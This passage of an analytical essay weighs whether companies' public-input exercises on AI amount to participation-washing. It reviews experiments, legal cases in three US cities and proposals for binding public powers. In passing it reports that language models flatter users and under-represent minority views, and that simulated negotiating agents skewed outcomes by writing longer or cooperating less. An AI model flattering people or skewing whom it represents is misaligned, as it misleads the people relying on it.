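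The interview made people feel more heard but didn't significantly raise most of the other measures. The display also increased trust less among people who had been interviewed. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these participants may have felt more invested and so reacted worse to losing. If they are right, a company that asks for people's detailed opinions and then overrules them could lose some of their trust.

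Google DeepMind has since measured perceptions of more automated input. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had 746 people try three ways of dividing an imaginary AI safety budget. In the first, people argued their case in a discussion with AI agents. In the second, an agent interviewed them and argued for them. In the third, they gave their views to a single AI model that decided alone. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for arguing their own case, 6.9 for the agent and 6.1 for the single model. Participants rated being represented by an agent about as fair as speaking for themselves.

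The fairness ratings don't show that the agents shared influence fairly. In simulated discussions, an agent pulled the final budget further towards its own side if it wrote longer messages, cooperated less or spoke later. The underlying model also affected the outcome. Anthis and colleagues suggest that agents could discuss confidential information that a company can't show to the public. That might make the input better informed, but the people the agents represent couldn't check the information behind the decision. The researchers describe the work as a proof of concept and recommend using agents to extend human participation without replacing it.

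Both experiments make plausible the premise that public input lends a company legitimacy. But they measured how participants reacted to a process, whereas the premise is mainly about people who hear of a company's exercise and never take part. Neither experiment tested whether such people become more willing to let the company decide. The premise remains unproved for the exercises by Anthropic and OpenAI.

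### Effects on demands for regulation

The claim that public-input exercises weaken demands for law has even less support, and one early exercise offers some evidence against it. In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to submit and rank statements about making AI safe, with OpenAI as a "committed audience". According to Democracy Technologies, one of the two most popular statements called for sufficient regulation. Concern about overregulation came last. Taking part evidently didn't stop participants from wanting outside control, and the published results gave supporters of regulation something to cite.

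OpenAI responded with a general commitment to explore public input, and the report on the exercise listed no specific steps the company had taken. A critic could say that companies defuse demands this way without meeting them. But the exercise had no comparison group, so it can't show whether participants would have wanted even more regulation if they hadn't taken part. In a better test, researchers would tell a random half of a sample about a company's public-input process and then ask everyone whether they support a particular AI law. Researchers could also check whether legislators or lobbyists cite such processes as a reason not to act.

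Until someone does this, the full argument is a reasonable suspicion based on the history of planning and development. A narrower objection is that a company should not describe its survey as public control if it keeps the final say, whether or not anybody believes the description.

### The same tools outside companies

Lazar and Manuali acknowledge that technology companies funded many projects that use language models for democratic purposes, and that some people might dismiss these as "democracy-washing". They deliberately set aside the funding and the motives behind it, and ask whether the tools serve the values that make democracy worth having. They look at four uses: summarising what people say, combining their opinions, predicting how they would vote, and running discussions.

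They want language models kept well away from formal democratic decisions, because people with unequal power and deep disagreements need fair procedures that they can inspect. They are more hopeful about using the models in informal public life, where people look for information, organise and hold leaders to account. Someone using this approach can find fault with a sincere project and merit in a self-interested one. But the approach leaves out an effect that interests critics of company exercises: a tool may summarise opinions well and still help a company claim authority it doesn't have.

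Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue for AI-assisted deliberation. Citizens' assemblies usually have between 50 and 200 members, while online forums admit thousands but often become hostile or repetitive. AI can translate, moderate and summarise for a large group at little extra cost per person. It can also suggest more considerate wording, which in one experiment improved political conversations without changing participants' policy views. Enríquez and colleagues want people to make the judgments themselves, and favour open-source platforms that communities can inspect and adapt.

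Language models tend to flatter users, and their summaries under-represent minority opinions. The evidence shows that the parts of the process can work in carefully designed settings, but not yet that they work reliably elsewhere. These problems would affect a city government as much as an AI company.

Even so, their case is a good answer to anyone who thinks deliberative tools are inherently participation-washing. Polis, which Anthropic used to collect rules for a model it never released, has also fed public opinion into Taiwan's political system. The objection to company exercises is about who commissions the process and what they must do with the result, so changing the software, even to an open-source platform, doesn't address it. A city council that runs its consultation on such a platform can still ignore residents unless some rule obliges it to act.

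## Whether binding powers for participants would answer the critique

If companies can overrule the people they consult, an obvious solution is to give those people powers the companies can't take back. This assumes that participation is worth strengthening, which the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich disputed in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022).

### Whether participation is the right remedy

According to *Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024), Himmelreich favours deliberation about how to govern AI and doesn't oppose democratic control of it, but he denies that more participation is always better. Participation takes money and time, and it can produce worse decisions. Three conditions can justify these drawbacks: coercive power, pervasive effects on people's lives, and people's involvement in a shared system of cooperation. Himmelreich argues that AI brings about none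 of them. An algorithm in a courtroom is coercive only because courts already are. The pervasive effects come from the social structures around the software, and AI doesn't create or extend any system of cooperation.

Maas and Moreno Inglés grant that a single application may add no new coercion. But they argue that hospitals, banks and courts now rely on AI so heavily that people in modern societies can't opt out of it, which makes AI coercive in a broader sense.

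Himmelreich is more convincing on this point. Being unable to avoid something differs from being forced by somebody, and the broader sense of coercion would also cover electricity and bank cards. But if AI in policing is coercive because policing is, as he holds, it needs the same democratic approval as other police powers, and it doesn't always get it. As Pandey and Saxena (2026) recount in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Detroit's police department signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 without public input or the city council's approval.

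Maas and Moreno Inglés have the stronger case on pervasive effects. They argue that nobody can separate a system's effects from the society around it, because designers build values into the system. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, for example, uses a tool that scores families for the risk of child maltreatment. Pandey and Saxena cite an analysis in which the algorithm alone produced a 20% disparity between Black and white children in the rate of cases selected for investigation. Staff who used their own judgment reduced it to 9%. Society was equally unequal in both cases, so the weight the county gives the score also affects the disparity.

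Maas and Moreno Inglés don't answer the claim about cooperation. Their reply is therefore incomplete if all three conditions are necessary, but if any one is enough, pervasive effects can still justify some participation.

It may be more useful to ask the question about particular decisions than about AI as a whole. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) see a stronger case for democratic control when a decision affects outsiders, they can't reasonably opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the cost. A major change to a chatbot on which many people depend emotionally could meet these conditions, but a change to the colour of an app's buttons would not.

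### Participation with teeth

Maas and Moreno Inglés object to the arbitrary power of developers, even well-meaning ones. A kind dictator still dominates people, because nothing guarantees that the kindness will last. Similarly, participants have no security if a developer can exclude them at any time or choose which of their suggestions to consider. The EU's AI Act leaves much of this discretion in place. Its recitals encourage companies to involve outside stakeholders "when relevant" or "where appropriate", and the companies decide when that is.

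Maas and Moreno Inglés propose a law to give participation "teeth" by putting an independent person or body into the design process. This party would have special training, suggest whom to invite, and check that developers took the participants' views into account. Developers would have to disclose what participants told them and how they used it, and participants could contest the result. The law wouldn't fix the number of participants or list the groups to include, because even hospitals in the same country differ in how they diagnose and treat patients.

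These powers are weaker than the word "teeth" suggests, because participants could demand an answer but couldn't stop a system. Yet Maas and Moreno Inglés themselves think that avoiding participation-washing requires a chance to refuse development altogether. In the invented housing case, the tenants could make the authority explain why it ignored them, but the software would still go live.

The outside check is still worth having, provided the developer doesn't control the checker. A commitment that AI executives signed at the White House in September 2026 lacks this safeguard. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, reports that it leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions.

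### Different owners

Maas and Moreno Inglés think law alone won't be enough, because companies also draw power from owning what AI needs, above all computing power. They look to platform cooperatives, online services that workers or users own, and to the political theorist James Muldoon's "platform socialism", in which people would manage digital assets at the most local level possible. One Project's *How to Make AI*, a campaign page, proposes that the public hold governing stakes in powerful AI companies.

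Owners with enough votes can replace a company's managers, so a change of ownership would redistribute far more power than a right to contest decisions would. But the power would go to the new owners, who may not be the people a system affects. A worker-owned firm could still sell harmful screening software to a housing authority. Te Hiku's control of its recordings shows that a community can own language data, but owning a large model is harder because it also needs data centres. Maas and Moreno Inglés concede that platform socialism still lacks a clear roadmap.

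### How much of a decision to hand over

Ovadya and colleagues' Democracy Levels framework grades how much of a decision an authority has transferred to a democratic process. It resembles Arnstein's ladder but separates tasks such as drafting a rule, making it binding and deciding when to reopen it. In the invented example below, a lab has to decide whether its chatbot may act as a romantic companion.

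| Level | What the public process does | The lab's decision about companions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Executives write the rule |
| 1 | Informs the decision | The lab convenes 500 people when it chooses, hears their advice and writes the rule itself |
| 2 | Drafts the decision | The 500 people write a rule, which takes effect unless the lab amends or vetoes it on grounds fixed beforehand |
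| 3 | Makes a binding decision | The lab must apply their rule if it is lawful and technically possible |
| 4 | Starts automatically | The lab has promised a new binding process before every release of a more lifelike chatbot |
| 5 | Governs itself | Public bodies that check one another decide when to reopen the question and how to run the process |

Ovadya and colleagues tentatively place Anthropic's public constitution at Level 1. It could have reached Level 2 if Anthropic had decided beforehand how it would merge, accept or reject the public's statements. They place Meta's Oversight Board at Level 4 for its rulings on individual posts, which bind the company, but at Level 1 for its advice on general policy. Meta didn't design the board to represent the public. A higher level can do harm, because a company may bind itself to the decision of a badly informed or unrepresentative group. Ovadya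 and colleagues therefore assess the quality of the process separately.

When a company advertises public control, the levels would help critics establish how much control the public has. But each level applies only within a particular area, which the company may choose. A lab could put its companion rules at Level 5 and still decide alone whether to train a more powerful model. It could also break its promise, which is why Ovadya and colleagues ask whether an authority can legally bind itself.

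Ovadya and colleagues also tell companies that democratic processes, in several critical areas, cost substantially less than reacting to regulation or a forced reorganisation under antitrust law. Two of them worked at Meta. This argument comes close to what critics fear, because they recommend participation partly as a cheaper alternative to outside control. But they don't want participation to replace regulation. They call government action crucial and apply the same levels to regulators.

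### An assembly outside the labs

Even a lab that bound itself at Level 5 couldn't bind its competitors. Landemore and Tang (2026) start from this problem in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower improvement of AI models, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours. Landemore and Tang argue that the labs still can't simply slow down, because each fears that the others will race ahead. The US and Chinese governments have the same fear about each other.

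Landemore and Tang compare AI development to a stag hunt, a parable from game theory. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but each could leave to catch a hare, a smaller but surer meal. All of them prefer the stag, so they stay if they trust one another. In AI, the stag is a pace slow enough for safety, and the hare is a temporary lead. The players therefore need assurance more than coercion. They need a way to verify what the others do and a witness everyone believes. Evaluators hired by the labs and using the labs' own risk thresholds can't reassure a rival government. Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both labs and governments.

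It is unclear whom such an assembly would bind. If the stag hunt is the right model, it might not need to bind anyone, because labs and states would slow down once they trusted the others to do so. But a lab or state that valued a lasting lead above shared safety would keep going, even if a witness assured it that the others had slowed down. Ordinary citizens can judge what pace is acceptable, but the assembly would also depend on inspectors to find out how fast the labs are going.

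A month earlier, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore had explained more specifically how a related plan for a global AI constitution would bind governments and companies. AI companies would first use their chatbots to consult people. Online discussions would follow, then local and national assemblies, and finally a global one. The constitution would bind in the same way as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court could enforce it, but governments and companies that ignored it would damage their reputations. Those that refused to take part could also lose access to joint safety research or to favourable supplies of chips.

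The threat over chips is credible only if the states and companies that control the supply carry it out, and they are among the bodies the constitution is supposed to restrain. The first stage is also open to capture, since the labs' own models would turn people's answers into a draft. Landemore accepts that such a draft would have limited legitimacy. She wants the United Nations to convene the final assembly so that the companies don't own the process.

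### Refusal and organising

In *We Will Not Be Pacified by Participation*, Ahmed argues that many participation schemes repeat an old employers' tactic. In 1919, American industrial leaders proposed "works councils" as a substitute for unions. In one such system, farm equipment workers and managers had equal numbers of representatives, but this gave the workers little power because votes on pay rises ended in ties, which the company president broke. The council discussed how to keep the lunchroom milk colder, but major changes to the pace of work were off the agenda. The company also used the council to learn which workers might cause trouble.

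Ahmed contrasts this with a metalworks factory where union-allied researchers helped workers study a new production control system. They found that it would centralise control over the pace and organisation of their work. Managers called the workers' objections "psychological resistance", but the union campaigned against the system and stopped its installation. The workers could act on the research because they already had a union, but they could only block the system, not redesign it.

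Ahmed declines to argue for specific solutions and points to existing campaigns. At Rutgers University, the faculty union and local organisations studied the concerns of students and residents, then began a campaign on low wages, housing and health care. Ahmed also criticises researchers who want AI to "serve the interests of all", because the interests of employers and workers conflict. William Isaac and Shakir Mohamed, who later co-wrote *Power to the People?*, used that phrase in an essay with a colleague.

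The proposal to organise explains better than the others how people get a veto. But organising doesn't replace participation for everyone. Ahmed acknowledges that workers without a union have no structure for bargaining, and a family under investigation by a welfare agency can't go on strike against it. Such families may need legal rights, even if other people have to organise to win them.

### Legal powers in three American cases

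Pandey and Saxena examined how participation works in practice, including where the law requires it. They read 22 documents, including contracts, evaluations, ordinances and meeting records, about three public-sector systems. They noted whose voices appeared, how the documents described public input and official decisions, and what community groups had said elsewhere that the official documents left out.

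Allegheny County officials wrote that community engagement had been a priority and counted six meetings about the project. The stakeholders they named included caseworkers, service providers, advocacy groups and a family court judge. The families the tool scores don't appear as participants in any of the documents. At the community meetings, presenters assured people that the tool used only data the county already had. An ethical review focused on accuracy and didn't address whether signs of poverty should count as signs of danger to a child, a question that affected families had raised in separate research. Some of these families may have attended a meeting, but nothing in the documents suggests that officials considered the families' objection.

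Opponents of police facial recognition in Detroit did get a hearing. In September 2020 the activist Tawana Petty told the city council that the police were using a racially biased technology against Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. A council member replied that victims of crime wanted every available tool, and the council voted to extend the contract. Pandey and Saxena argue that Petty's criticism of racial surveillance was recorded as one preference among others. Their source for the exchange is a radio station's news report, which is weak evidence of how the council's own records treated her. The council may also have heard her objection fully and still voted against it, as elected councils often do.

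A 2021 Detroit ordinance requires a public hearing and a council vote before the police deploy new surveillance technology, except in emergencies ("exigent circumstances"). The police decide what counts as an emergency, and the council gives its approval in closed session. Petty warned that repeated extensions could cancel out the rule. A citizens' assembly could help with this kind of loophole. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* recommends that assemblies set limits on officials' emergency powers in advance and later review whether officials acted legitimately. The limits would need legal force, or the police could ignore them.

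Oakland went furthest. After residents organised against a surveillance centre, the city created a Privacy Advisory Commission in 2016. Under a later ordinance, the city council can approve surveillance technology only after considering the commission's recommendation and finding that the benefits outweigh the costs. Yet the commission had nine volunteer members and no full-time staff, and a lawsuit alleged that the police and the City Attorney's Office had withheld documents it requested.

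Pandey and Saxena credit Oakland's partial success to four conditions: the city's legal power to refuse existed before any consultation began, the reviewing body was independent of the police, the agency had to justify its request, and review continued every year. But the power to refuse belongs to the council, and the commission only advises it. Oakland therefore did more to strengthen elected politicians' control over the police than to give participants a veto. This still answers part of the critique, because the police can no longer buy surveillance technology on their own authority and hold a consultation afterwards.

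### The legibility trap

Pandey and Saxena blame these failures on what they call the "legibility trap". They borrow the idea from the political scientist James Scott, who described how states simplify social life so that they can administer it. An agency has to document participation to account for it, so it records what fits categories chosen beforehand, such as attendance figures and comments on data security. A demand not to deploy the system at all often doesn't fit, so the agency leaves it out. A legal duty to consult may not help, since officials prove that they complied by producing the same kind of record.

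They add that repeated silence harms people by weakening their sense that they can address those in power at all. Petty said she was "beyond exhausted" after years of campaigning. One activist's statement is weak evidence for a distinct kind of harm, but it shows a burden of participation that meeting counts don't measure.

The trap explains Allegheny County much better than Detroit. Pandey and Saxena say that Detroit officials documented opposition to the facial recognition contract but lost the demand for non-deployment. Yet opposing the contract is very close to asking the police not to use the technology. The opponents' problem was mainly a lack of votes, rather than the lack of a category for their demand. The trap can also be escaped, since Pandey and Saxena recommend that agencies publish demands for non-deployment. A law could require agencies to publish these demands and answer them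 in writing.

The paper's method limits how far its thesis applies. Deciding what a document leaves out takes interpretation, and the two researchers who coded the documents settled their differences by discussion, without reporting how often they had agreed. They chose the three cases to illustrate different forms of the trap, so the cases can't show how common it is. The paper is also inconsistent about the emergency exception, which it places in Oakland's law in the introduction and in Detroit's in the findings.

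All three cases concern public agencies, and a company may have no duty to keep a public record. But a similar omission is easy to find in company exercises. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a poll in which 63% of Americans favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction so that safeguards could be introduced. OpenAI's survey asked people to rank chatbot answers, which gave them no direct way to ask for a pause. The survey was about chatbot behaviour, however, so the omission may reflect OpenAI's choice of subject more than its record-keeping.

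Pandey and Saxena say that one case would prove them wrong, if a well-designed participatory project gave a community real accountability over a deployed public-sector AI system without any outside legal authority. They found none in the research they reviewed. This is a fair test of whether participation needs legal backing, but it doesn't test whether record-keeping filters out the most threatening demands. They also treat Oakland's success as a partial escape from the trap and its failures as the trap returning, so almost any result there would fit their argument.

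A better test could use the 25 American jurisdictions that had passed similar surveillance laws by 2021. Researchers could collect recordings of public hearings and have coders who don't know the hypothesis compare them with the official summaries. If demands not to deploy made it into the summaries at the same rate as milder comments, the claim about filtering would be wrong. Researchers could then compare how often agencies dropped or changed a purchase in these jurisdictions and in similar ones without such a law. If the rates were about the same, the case for binding powers would be much weaker.
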